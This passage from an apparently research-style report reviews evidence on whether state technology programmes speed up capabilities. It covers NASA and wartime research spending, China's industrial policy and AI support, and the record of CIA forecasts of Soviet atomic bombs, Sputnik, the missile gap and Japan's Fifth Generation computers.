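NASA's money flowed to those counties, and their factories grew. Each dollar paid to contractors raised manufacturing value added by about $1.60, both during the space race and afterwards. This is similar to the effect of ordinary public spending, for which earlier estimates range up to 2.0. Kantor and Whalley found no evidence that nearby firms became more productive by learning from NASA's contractors. Inventors moved towards the space counties, so the gains there could have come at the expense of other places, but the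 researchers calculated that the national effect was about as large as the local one.

The result is a lower bound on the technological benefits because it leaves out NASA's own laboratories, the universities it paid, industries other than manufacturing, and anything that foreigners learned. Gross and Sampat, describing the same work, call the multiplier large, and it is respectable for public spending. But it isn't evidence that spending on Moon rockets did more for the economy, per dollar, than spending on roads.

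Both pairs of researchers can be right, partly because they measured different things. Inventors in a county could file 40% more electronics patents while the productivity of its factories barely changed, since most patents have little effect on output. The programmes also funded different work. The Office spread its contracts over radar, penicillin, jet propulsion and early computing, and much of the work took place in university laboratories. In 1965 companies employed 90% of the people working for NASA and universities employed 1.7%, and most of those companies were building hardware for one customer with unusual needs.

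Before 1940 Washington funded very little research outside agriculture, so the Office's money reached fields that the government had neglected. By 1958, however, the United States had been paying for large military research programmes for well over a decade, and NASA added to a crowded field. In theory, the later money should therefore have had a smaller effect, but two episodes are too few to confirm this explanation. Surveys of space scientists soon after the Moon landings also suggest that NASA's contributions to technology were mostly incremental.

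### Secrecy and the productivity of mobilisation

The long-run gains that Gross and Sampat found came after the war, when most of the Office's work had become public. Daniel Gross has separately studied inventions that the government kept secret. During the war the US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials, which barred inventors from disclosing their work or filing for patents abroad. Gross found that the orders restricted commercial use and reduced and delayed later inventions that would have built on the secret ones, though they seem to have kept sensitive technology out of view.

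Secrecy therefore makes a new technology more surprising to foreigners but slows its progress, because it keeps the idea from most of the people at home who could improve on it. The wartime secrecy orders slowed progress only to a limited extent because officials lifted nearly all of them when the fighting ended. A programme that kept its results secret for decades would probably slow progress more. The effect also depends on how many people are working on the problem, since a programme that was the only serious effort in its field might have no outside inventors to hold back.

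The economic historian Alexander Field disputes more broadly that the war was good for American technology. He argues that mobilisation lowered manufacturing productivity, leaving it below its 1941 level in 1948. Factories had to switch from familiar products to unfamiliar ones, wait for scarce materials, and then switch back after the war. Their experience building bombers and cargo ships was of little use once the orders stopped.

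Field's view is compatible with steep experience curves. Suppose a car factory with a productivity index of 100 converts to aircraft engines, starts at 40 and reaches 90 two years later. The engine line's productivity has more than doubled, and Lafond's team and Ilzetzki measure this gain, but the factory still produces less than if it had kept making cars. Ilzetzki also compares plants in the same month, so the comparison excludes any disruption common to all of them.

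His result is therefore not evidence against Field's. But Field's counterfactual is harder to establish, because he has to judge how fast factories would have improved in peacetime after 1941, when the economy was still recovering from the Depression. Prices and product quality are also hard to measure in a war economy, so a comparison of 1941 with 1948 depends on how well the statistics adjust for them.

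### Why none of these results gives a date

The wartime studies provide a good deal of evidence about production costs but very little about whether state programmes made technologies arrive sooner. An experience curve starts with the first unit, so it can't show when that unit would have been produced without the programme. Most wartime factories were also mass-producing fixed designs, which made the data easier to analyse but kept changes in quality to a minimum. Gross and Sampat count patents and jobs, and Kantor and Whalley measure factory output. Radar and mass-produced penicillin are among the best-known achievements of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, but patent counts can't show whether they came one year early or ten.

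Forecasters can still turn these results into dates when a capability depends only on a lower price. If a solar panel or a battery becomes useful below a certain cost, the split between experience and the time trend gives an estimate of how many years earlier it reaches that cost, as in the battery example. The equation does not help when a capability depends on an unsolved problem. The plutonium bomb needed a new way of setting off its fuel, which building more of the earlier bombs would not have provided.

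## Company and sector data on China's industrial policy

China now supplies the largest body of data on state-directed investment, and forecasters today are more likely to be thinking about China than about America's wartime contracts. Economists can trace Chinese support through tax surveys, company accounts, land sales and millions of government documents. But no event like the war determined which industries got support. Officials chose them, often because they looked profitable, so researchers need a model to estimate what would have happened without the money. Two recent estimates disagree even about whether the support makes the economy more or less productive.

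### How the support reaches companies

*Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) reconstructs from Chinese-language sources how China's industrial policy is meant to work, but doesn't test whether it does. Planners sort industries into three types. Future industries, such as quantum computing and humanoid robots, have no real market yet. They become emerging industries once they have a product that sells. Traditional industries, such as textiles, then buy the new technology, which gives its makers their first customers. Firms compete for state support in something like a tournament, and the winners get preferential access to state-controlled resources, including credit, land, energy and data.

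Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to sort more than 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, and checked the results by combining several models and reading a sample by hand. About 770,000 of the documents were industrial policies. Central bodies issued only 13% of these, provinces 45% and cities 39%. Cash subsidies appeared in 41% of the policies, so a researcher who counts nothing else will miss most of them.

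This is one reason estimates of the total differ so much. DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022) estimated that China spent at least 1.73% of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, with cheap bank credit as the largest item. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have since estimated more than twice that share.

### The IMF's estimate of the loss

Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China*, first estimated the value of four kinds of support for favoured sectors: cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. They used the financial reports of listed companies and the land registry, and converted each kind of support into an equivalent sum of public money. For instance, if a firm borrows 1 billion yuan at two percentage points below the rate it would otherwise pay, the state has in effect given it 20 million yuan a year. The four kinds of support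 totalled about 4% of GDP a year, and tax benefits made up a growing share.

They then used a model of the economy to estimate how much the policies had distorted the use of labour and capital across a broader sample of firms. Such models usually assume that in an efficient economy the last machine or worker adds the same value everywhere. If an extra machine adds much less in one industry than in another, too much capital has gone to the first. The researchers measured how these gaps varied with the policies each industry received, then calculated how much more the economy would produce without the part of the gaps that the policies explained. Subsidies tended to cause excess production, while trade and regulatory barriers held production down. Together, the policies lowered total factor productivity by about 1.2%.

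A hypothetical example shows why the loss is so much smaller than the spending. Two industries each produce output equal to ten times the square root of their capital. With 100 units of capital each, they produce 200 in total. If subsidies draw 30 units from the second industry into the first, the first produces 114 and the second 83.7, for a total of 197.7. Misallocating 30% of the second industry's capital therefore reduces total output by 1.2%. The loss is small because the first units to move are nearly as productive in their new industry as in their old one.

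The 4% is also mostly a transfer from taxpayers, savers and local governments to firms, which can still spend it on something useful. Adding it to the 1.2%, which measures lost output, would be a mistake.

The 1.2% estimate depends on listed companies being a fair guide to the support other firms receive, and on the gaps in returns reflecting policy more than accounting errors. It covers only misallocation, so it would mostly exclude the effects of subsidised firms learning to make better batteries, or of officials handing contracts to their relatives. It is modest as a share of all the misallocation in China. In 2009 the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated that Chinese manufacturing would have been 30% to 50% more productive if capital and labour had been spread across its factories as efficiently as in the United States.

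### Why cheap credit might help

*Preferential Credit Policy with Sectoral Markup Heterogeneity* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a flaw that exists before the government intervenes. Firms with market power charge a high *markup*, the ratio of price to cost, and so sell less than they would under stronger competition. Industries full of such firms end up too small. In the invented example, suppose market power has left the first industry with only 70 units of capital and the second with 130, so that output is again 197.7. If cheap loans then draw 30 units into the first industry, output rises to 200, whereas the same shift lowered output in the earlier case.

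For this to happen, the credit has to go to industries with high markups. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does, using Chinese tax survey data on manufacturers. They estimated each firm's markup from its spending on materials relative to its sales. In a simple comparison, the link between a sector's markup and its credit subsidy was not distinguishable from zero. The link became strong once they used differences between provinces to isolate changes in markups that the subsidies could not have caused. This may well be the right correction, but the main result relies heavily on it.

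They then built a model in which subsidies rise with markups and compared manufacturing productivity with what it would be without the distortions that markups cause. Productivity was 2.89% below that level with preferential credit and 5.52% below it without. When they changed the assumption about how readily customers switch between competing products, the losses fell to 0.48% and 3.01%, but the gap between them stayed at about 2.5 percentage points.

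Cheap loans also sustain *zombie firms*, which would close if they had to pay normal interest. Chen and colleagues found more of these firms in the more heavily subsidised sectors. In a second version of their model, which allows firms to open and close, the policy cut the productivity loss by 5.54 points through better allocation between sectors and by 1.06 points through new ideas from extra entrants, but added 2.71 points by helping weaker firms survive. Together, these effects reduced the loss by 3.89 points.

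The assumption in their model most open to challenge is that all firms in a sector get the same subsidy. Xu (2024), in *Industrial Policy and State Ownership*, found that Chinese commercial banks respond to industrial policy under political pressure, which skews credit towards state-owned firms. If the cheap loans in a high-markup industry go to its least productive companies, the industry grows to the right size, but too much of its output comes from those companies.

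| | Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies covered | Cash, tax, credit and land support, with trade and regulatory barriers | Preferential credit only |
| Firms covered | A broad sample across sectors | Manufacturers |
| Comparison | The economy without the misallocation that the policies cause | Manufacturing with and without cheap credit, when markups already misplace capital |
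| Effect of the policies on productivity | About 1.2% lower | About 2.6 points higher |

Both results can be true. Cheap credit could help even if the package it belongs to does harm overall, for example through land discounts and trade barriers. The results also apply to different amounts of output. Manufacturing is about a quarter of China's economy, so a 2.6% gain there equals roughly 0.7% of the whole economy, ignoring any effects on other sectors.

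In *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency* (2026), a plain-language account of their study, Chen and colleagues accept that the same credit would make matters worse if it went to low-return or declining sectors. Evidence from the wider region suggests that this happens often. In *A New Wave of Industrial Policy in Asia-Pacific* (2026), another IMF working paper, Arias, Georgieva and colleagues found that governments in most Asia-Pacific economies had tended to support less productive industries, and that the typical firm's productivity tended to fall after the support arrived. Subsidies helped exports for about three years. These findings are averages over many countries and policies, and don't show that China's banks make the same mistake.

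### Cities that copy one another

China's cities run their own industrial policies, which gives researchers hundreds of local attempts to compare. Fang and colleagues found that cities tend to back industries in which they are already strong, and that richer cities do this better. But cities also copy other governments, partly because local officials follow the provinces above them and compete with their neighbours for promotion. A mayor who moves to a new city tends to favour the same industries there. Since 2013, as power has moved back towards Beijing, cities have followed the choices of higher levels of government more closely.

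Copying an industry that pioneer cities had already backed was often useless or harmful. *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, the Stanford research centre SCCEI's summary of the work, reports that follower cities attracted smaller and less productive firms with lower revenues and profits. The followers also used research support less and adapted policies less to local conditions. Cities with similar policies protected their own firms more, so companies increasingly traded within city limits. Poorer cities are more likely to follow orders from above, so part of the gap between followers and pioneers may come from the followers' existing weaknesses rather than the copying.

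Copying also wastes the main advantage of having many local governments, which is that they can try different things. If ten cities all back the same battery design, they have little more chance of success than one city would.

SCCEI reports that firms in supported industries received 6% more subsidies and were 2.3 percentage points more likely to get long-term loans, and that more new firms opened in those industries. Fang and colleagues describe the link with productivity as positive but short-lived. Research support, equity investment and industrial clusters were associated with higher productivity, while policies that encouraged many firms to enter were associated with lower productivity.

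In *China's Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur combined data on shipyards worldwide with a model of how yards open, invest and close. They found that Chinese subsidies greatly raised the country's shipbuilding investment and world market share but left the industry fragmented, with idle yards. They judged that the gain in market share could justify subsidies for production and investment, but that subsidies for opening new yards were wasteful. Two studies with quite different data and methods have therefore found that subsidizing extra entrants is the worst use of the money.

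### Made in China 2025, sector by sector

The best-known Chinese programme is Made in China 2025, which the government announced in 2015. It named ten sectors, including semiconductors, new materials and industrial automation, and aimed to reduce imports and make Chinese firms competitive abroad. Much of this meant catching up with foreign firms, so meeting a target often did not count as a capability gain under the definition used here.

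China's record looks strong when judged by sector. In 2024 researchers at Bloomberg rated China as a world leader in five of 13 key technologies, including electric vehicles, solar panels and high-speed rail, and as catching up quickly in seven others. Chen and colleagues note that China accounted for nearly 60% of the world's electric vehicle purchases after a decade of support, and that BYD, a Chinese carmaker, overtook Tesla as the largest seller of electric cars at the end of 2023. China has progressed more slowly in advanced chips and airliners, and its C919 airliner still uses imported engines.

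The programme looks much weaker in company data. Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li compared listed Chinese firms that took part with those that did not. They found that participants received more innovation subsidies, but found little statistical evidence that participants became more productive, more profitable or better at producing patents.

Several things could reconcile these verdicts. Listed firms are a minority of the companies in each sector, and a programme could shift production towards the best firms without improving the average participant. Timing also matters. The government designated electric vehicles a strategic industry in 2009, six years before Made in China 2025, so the plan can't account for all that followed. Support for displays also began long before 2015. China imported all the LCD panels for its televisions in the early 2000s and made about half the world's panels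 by 2021. Measuring from 2015 will therefore overstate the plan's effect and understate the effect of two decades of support.

None of this evidence shows how many years China's industrial policy brought progress forward. Chinese subsidies probably made electric cars cheap sooner, since they helped battery makers gain experience faster. But Tesla and the Korean and Japanese battery makers were also making progress, and nobody can say how soon they would have reached the same prices with a smaller Chinese market.

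### AI companies as suppliers to the state

Governments can give AI companies data that investors cannot. A 2023 study by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined Chinese facial recognition firms that sold their services to the police. Firms with these contracts could train their software on surveillance video. Because some police departments had many cameras and others few, the economists could compare firms whose contracts came with a lot of data to firms whose contracts came with little. Both groups gained money and prestige from having a government customer, so a difference between them probably reflects the data.

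The firms with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more software for customers outside the government. State purchases had helped private products, much as American wartime research helped later electronics firms. The finding probably applies poorly to language models, because developers train those largely on text from the internet and the police hold no comparable store of it. The number of software products also doesn't show whether any of them was the best in the world.

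Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman later studied China's state venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, with Wenwei Peng. The state funds invested across more of the country than private funds did and chose AI firms whose earlier performance was weaker. Those firms then grew faster than the firms that private funds had chosen, and private investors often invested in the same companies after the state did. Officials may have found good firms in places that private investors ignored. But the faster growth doesn't prove good judgement, because weak firms have more room to improve and a state investor can bring its companies customers and permits.

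The evidence on national AI plans comes from many countries. In *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues used about 1.6 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019 to compare inventors in countries that had adopted a national AI policy with inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one. They followed the same inventors over time, so a country's general rise in AI could not easily explain the result. They counted a patent as more novel the less its text resembled that of other AI patents.

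After a national policy began, inventors filed more novel patents, and a larger share of their patents were novel. Novel patents took longer to develop and were more likely to become breakthroughs, but also more likely to receive no citations. Over the same period, inventors' total output grew more slowly than in countries without a policy, and their average citations also fell behind. Output began to recover after about three years, especially for breakthrough patents.

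A forecaster could take this as a reason to expect a dip before any gain, but the evidence for a later recovery has to come mainly from early starters such as the United States, whose first policy the researchers date to 2011. China's first AI plans in the data date from 2016 and 2017, and the patents stop at 2019, which leaves little time to observe a recovery there. The data also end before the large language models that now define the field. A government that seeks novel work and gets it may still not have brought any particular capability forward.

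### Ding's argument about adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks people who study rival states pay too much attention to who invents first. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, adds most to a country's power when it spreads through the whole economy, which takes decades and many ordinary engineers. Germany led much of the science in chemicals and electricity in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook the other powers because it trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine production more widely. Japan took the lead in several electronics industries in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which used computers across more of its economy.

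He applied the idea to China by sorting international indicators into two groups. Around 2020, China ranked on average about 14th in the world on indicators of innovation, such as research spending by top firms and the quality of leading universities, but about 47th on indicators of the spread of technology, such as access to digital tools. He also counted the universities with at least one researcher publishing at leading AI conferences, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. Schindowski and colleagues write that China's emphasis on links between industries is meant to solve the "diffusion deficit" he described.

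Newer data support him less clearly. China has installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in recent years, well above its roughly 30% share of world manufacturing, so its factories are adopting at least this technology quickly. The figures for AI conflict. The official body that counts Chinese internet users reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population, but its count includes anyone who has used such a tool, however lightly. Microsoft estimated that about a sixth of working-age people in China used AI that year, compared with more than a quarter in the United States. It relied largely on data from its own products, adjusted for its market share, which is a shaky method in a country where most people use Chinese apps.

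Neither figure measures whether firms use AI for work that matters, which is the subject of Ding's argument. The Chinese government clearly sees a gap, since its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for more than 70% penetration of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. Ding's theory also concerns national power over decades. If he is right, China could reach the frontier of AI on schedule and still gain less from it than the United States.

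### A poorer economy and an earlier breakthrough

Most of these studies measure averages, such as the productivity of the whole economy, of manufacturing or of the typical subsidised firm. A capability at the frontier depends on a few teams, and lower average productivity does not by itself delay them.

If Chinese productivity grows by 1.2% a year, the IMF's estimated 1.2% loss from misallocation puts the economy one year behind where it would otherwise be. It stays one year behind for as long as the loss lasts, and falls further behind only if the misallocation gets worse.

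State investment can speed up progress at the frontier even if it makes the country poorer on average. In the earlier example, where a state triples research effort in one field for three years, progress came forward by 2.2 years when λ was 0.5. A country could therefore be a year poorer on average while its chosen technology arrives two years sooner. This can easily happen because the sums are small. Liu and colleagues put China's public AI budget at an average of $2.64 billion a year over the period they studied, roughly 0.02% of its GDP, so most of the waste that the IMF economists measured must have happened elsewhere.

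A poorer economy can afford less research, but this effect is tiny. If research effort fell by the same 1.2%, with λ still at 0.5, progress would slow by about 0.6%, a delay of about three weeks over ten years.

Inefficiency does more harm at the frontier when it uses up resources the leading teams need. For example, engineers in follower cities who design nearly identical electric cars could be working on better batteries instead. Price wars between subsidised rivals also cut the profits that the best firms would have spent on research, although they increase output and move the industry along its experience curve. For AI, the scarce resources are experienced researchers and advanced chips. If ministries and cities spread those across dozens of similar models, the leading laboratory gets fewer of them, which could delay it by months or years rather than weeks. This delay would not show up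 in national productivity figures, because even a severe slowdown at the best laboratory would hardly change the average for the whole economy.

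## Forecasts of rival state programmes against what happened

Figures for a whole economy reveal little about what a rival's best laboratory is about to produce, so governments ask intelligence agencies to forecast it. The United States has declassified many of its Cold War forecasts of Soviet weapons programmes. Most give a year or a number, so anyone can check them against what happened. The best-known cases include both underestimates and overestimates.

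| Subject | Date made | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 | 29 August 1949 | Underestimate of 3 years 10 months |
| First Soviet thermonuclear test | June 1953 | Full-scale test very unlikely before mid-1954 | Limited device, 12 August 1953 | Underestimate of 11 months, or none, depending on the definition |
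| First satellite | March 1957 | Possible during 1957 | 4 October 1957 | None |
| Soviet long-range missile launchers in mid-1961 | February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 4 | Overestimate, 35 to 50 times |
| The same in mid-1963 | February 1960 | 350 to 450 | 91 | Overestimate, 4 to 5 times |
| The same in mid-1963 | September 1961 | 75 to 125 | 91 | None |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | 1980s | Japanese leadership in computing | Few users | Overestimate, with no agreed figure |

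### The Soviet atomic bomb

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one.

Later accounts disagree about the size of the error. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the 1948 memorandum as evidence that the bomb came at least five years earlier than expected, which would require a forecast of the first bomb in mid-1954 or later. The only year that late in the memorandum is 1955, by which the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have at most 20 bombs, or 50 if the first came in 1950. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the error at nearly three years, and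 History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) puts it at one to four.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) shows that the CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb became less accurate as analysts worked on them. In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that it would come before 1953. They repeated their 1948 forecast five days before the test, and Burr (2009) found that they repeated it again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. British intelligence came closer with a forecast of January 1951.

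The largest mistake concerned uranium. Prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the Americans and British had taken control of the rich deposits elsewhere. The CIA did not know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals. But it did know that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. So much pure calcium could only be for extracting uranium metal from ore, and it was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts inferred that the Soviets were building two large reactors, but they gave more weight to the prewar surveys and decided that the known reserves of ore could not support them.

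The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one in Chicago that first ran in December 1942. The first American test came 31 months after the Chicago reactor started, and 31 months from June 1947 gives January 1950, which they called the absolute lower limit.

American experience predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb test fairly well when counted from the right starting point, although Steury argues that it was not a valid timetable for the Soviet programme. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the test followed 32 months later. The analysts had the starting date wrong by about six months, and the rest of their error came mostly from the years they added to allow for scarce uranium.

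The close match may be partly luck, because the Soviets had advantages that offset their poor ore. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project, the US government had published a detailed report on the project in 1945, and German scientists were helping the Soviets produce uranium. The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work. CIA analysts believed until at least 1950 that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two, so it can explain at most about half of the error.

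The CIA's organisation made the Soviet bomb harder to forecast. Its estimating office produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but none was devoted to the bomb. The office was preoccupied with Berlin and a possible communist election victory in Italy. Many of the nuclear analysts were scientists, who may have been less used to working with reports from secret informants.

In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," because the estimate was only a few months out. He was measuring from the earliest date the CIA had thought possible for a Soviet bomb. The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date, and another senator called the forecast a very bad mis-estimate. The senator was right, because the bomb had arrived ten months before even the earliest date, which the CIA had considered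 only remotely possible.

The Soviet leadership was also surprised, because it did not know that American aircraft could collect radioactive debris from the test. It had kept the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its weapons work. A routine flight from Japan to Alaska picked up traces on 3 September, and Truman announced the test 20 days later.

### A thermonuclear test that is hard to score

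Thermonuclear weapons get some of their energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945. In March 1953, a draft of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for an Attack on the United States before Mid-1955* (1953) reported no evidence that the Soviets were developing one, but said field tests were possible by mid-1954. By June, in the CIA's *NIE-65* (1953), analysts thought the Soviets might test thermonuclear reactions by mid-1953. They considered a full-scale test before mid-1954 very unlikely if the Soviets relied on what Fuchs had disclosed.

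In August 1953 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, claimed that his country had a hydrogen weapon. American analysts wrote in the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) of 9 August that a field test was possible at any time, but that they saw no high-priority effort and the claim might be pure propaganda. The test took place three days later. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014), the Soviet government had given the work high priority after its first atomic test in 1949.

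Whether the June forecast was wrong depends on what counts as full scale. Atomic Archive's *The Soviets' "Joe-4" Bomb Makes its Mark* reports that the 1953 device yielded 200 to 400 kilotons, with only about a fifth of the energy from fusion. *Soviet Thermonuclear Development* supports the physicist Herbert York's view that it was not a "superbomb", the much more powerful type that the United States had tested in 1952. The Soviets first tested a superbomb in November 1955. If only a superbomb counts as full scale, the CIA was right that no such test would come before mid-1954, but if the 1953 device counts, the forecast was at least 11 months too late.

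### Sputnik and the people it surprised

The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 shocked the American public, but President Eisenhower had known for years that it was likely. In December 1955 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958. A month later CIA scientists thought a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the Soviet government spared no expense, which turned out to be slightly too early. By March 1957 the official estimate was that the Soviets could launch one that year.

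These were forecasts of what the Soviets could do. In an internal review in 1958, the CIA admitted that its analysts had never predicted a launch. As late as 30 September 1957, a CIA report based on a Soviet scientist's remarks gave the impression that no launch was imminent.

Eisenhower had also received warnings that being second would damage American prestige. He still chose Vanguard, a scientific satellite programme, over an Army proposal that could have been ready about a year earlier. He did not think he was in a race, so an accurate forecast did not lead him to choose the faster programme.

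The CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress, so most politicians learned of the Soviet satellite from the news. Most newspaper readers had never forecast one, so the size of their surprise can't be measured. Their surprise still had political consequences, including the creation in 1958 of the defence research agency that became DARPA. Forecasts of how a government will react to a rival's success therefore need to account for what voters expect as well as what officials have been told.

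### The missile gap

Sputnik went up on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In December 1957, American analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 such missiles ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which reproduces an internal review from 1968, calls this the greatest overestimate of the period.

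The analysts gradually lowered their forecasts. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) describes how a panel of outside missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959, but they had carried out only 15 by late August. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not the crash effort analysts had suspected in 1957. It still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

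In their next major estimate, approved in February 1960, the agencies counted launchers for the first time. They forecast 140 to 200 for mid-1961, when the Soviets actually had 4. The forecast was more than two years too early, since the Soviets had only 91 launchers in mid-1963.

The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few while engineers designed a better one. American analysts could not detect this decision, and the missile's successful tests made large-scale deployment look likely. Because the analysts could not observe most of the country, they would not conclude from a lack of evidence for launch sites that few existed.

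This caution was reasonable, but they relied instead on what the Soviets seemed able and eager to do. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. In January 1960, Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators suspected that officials had changed the basis of the estimates to hide a threat, and they questioned the CIA's director harshly.

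Better intelligence, including photographs, settled most of the uncertainty about Soviet missile numbers in 1961. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces (1961)* cut the estimate of current launchers to between 10 and 25. This was still too high, but its forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 was correct.

The Air Force ran the American bombers and long-range missiles, so a large Soviet force would strengthen its case for expansion. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the previous year's forecasts of Soviet launchers in mid-1961, which were 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. The ranking fits the services' interests, but even the lowest forecast was more than 12 times the real figure. Rivalry between the services can therefore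 explain why the forecasts differed, but not why they were all too high.

In September 1961, Air Force intelligence still believed that the Soviets had about 50 ICBM launchers. According to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), this was partly because aggressive Soviet foreign policy seemed to indicate a substantial force. British intelligence, working from very similar raw material but with different assumptions, forecast the ICBM force more accurately. But it did relatively poorly on Soviet medium-range missiles, so its method was not generally better.

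### Japan's computers

The alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project is harder to check against what happened, because it concerned technological leadership rather than an event with a date. Only the budget can be compared numerically. The Los Angeles Times described a "multibillion-dollar" campaign, which implies at least $2 billion. That is nearly five times what the project spent, though the newspaper may have been including the companies' own money.

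ICOT, the project's institute, made a much better technical forecast, since its machines reached the planned speed. The mistake was to assume that such a machine would also be able to think and hold a conversation, and that it would sell.

Unlike the Soviet missile programme, Japan's computer project was open. ICOT published its plans and invited foreign researchers, so secrecy cannot have caused the overestimate. Observers could see what the Japanese intended to build, but neither they nor the Japanese knew whether it would be useful.

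### The Hoover categories

Langan Riekhof and Lin, at Stanford's Hoover Institution, define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic field and requires a major response. They divide such surprises into six categories:

- a revolutionary discovery, such as penicillin;
- an innovation that arrives at an unexpected time;
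- a new use for existing technology, such as hobby drones in war;
- unexpectedly fast or wide adoption;
- side effects that appear long afterwards, as with asbestos;
- effects that depend on several technologies developing together.

The Soviet bomb is their main example of unexpected timing, and it is a valid one, although they misstate how far off the forecasts were. The 1953 test would be another, if it was a surprise at all.

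Langan Riekhof and Lin list Sputnik among older military surprises, as unexpected behaviour by a rival, but it does not fit their definition well. They say the surprised party must be a decision-maker responsible for policy, and the most important decision-maker had received repeated warnings. Sputnik led to a major response because the public was surprised. Langan Riekhof and Lin handle the Chinese AI company DeepSeek more carefully, noting that its 2025 model shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers.

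The missile gap and the Fifth Generation do not fit any of the six categories, which all concern technology that exists and has effects. Only the paper's older list covers capabilities that turned out not to exist, such as the weapons that American forces failed to find in Iraq. Yet overestimates can also be expensive. Britain and the United States began computing programmes in 1983 partly in response to the Japanese project, before anyone could know what it would achieve. A government that prepares only for rivals to do better than expected will tend to overspend when they do worse.

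The categories describe how a surprise came about, so they are useful for reviewing past cases. They don't help much with forecasting, because an analyst can rarely tell in advance which category an event will fall into or how large the forecasting error will be.

### What predicts the direction of the error

Secrecy seems to make forecasting errors larger without determining whether forecasts are too high or too low. The Soviet Union hid its bomb and its missile sites about equally well, but American analysts underestimated the bomb programme and overestimated the missile programme. The evidence they used in place of the hidden facts mattered more. In 1948 they relied on geological surveys that made the Soviets look weak, while in 1957 Soviet satellites and boasts gave them the opposite impression.

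An earlier demonstration of the technology by another country is a better sign that forecasters are underestimating a rival programme. By 1949 the Americans had already shown that an atomic bomb would work, so Soviet scientists could avoid dead ends and their government could spend without fear of total failure. Stolen designs and published reports saved more time. The same was true of thermonuclear weapons in 1953, though the Soviets partly followed their own design. By contrast, nobody had shown that a computer built for logic could hold a conversation, and observers overestimated Japan's Fifth Generation programme.

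The missile gap is only an apparent exception to this rule. Everyone knew from 1957 that ICBMs worked, but the question had changed from when the Soviets would build the first one to how many they would buy. A country that races to demonstrate a weapon may still decide not to mass-produce the first version, so forecasters should use separate evidence for each question.

In 1948 the CIA thought the Soviet Union could have at most about 50 atomic bombs by 1955. By March 1953 it had raised its forecast for mid-1955 to about 300, with a range of 200 to 600. Later estimates put the 1955 stockpile at about 200, so the CIA had gone from a large underestimate to a modest overestimate.

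The evidence that contempt for Soviet science distorted the forecasts is mixed. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris for the failure to use the Bitterfeld reports. But the surviving estimates were based on the supply of ore rather than a low opinion of Soviet physicists, and Hillenkoetter praised Soviet science after the test. Many Americans did underrate the Soviets before Sputnik, and respect for them may have pushed forecasts too high afterwards. The CIA's 1968 review lists the impression Sputnik made among the influences on the inflated missile forecasts.

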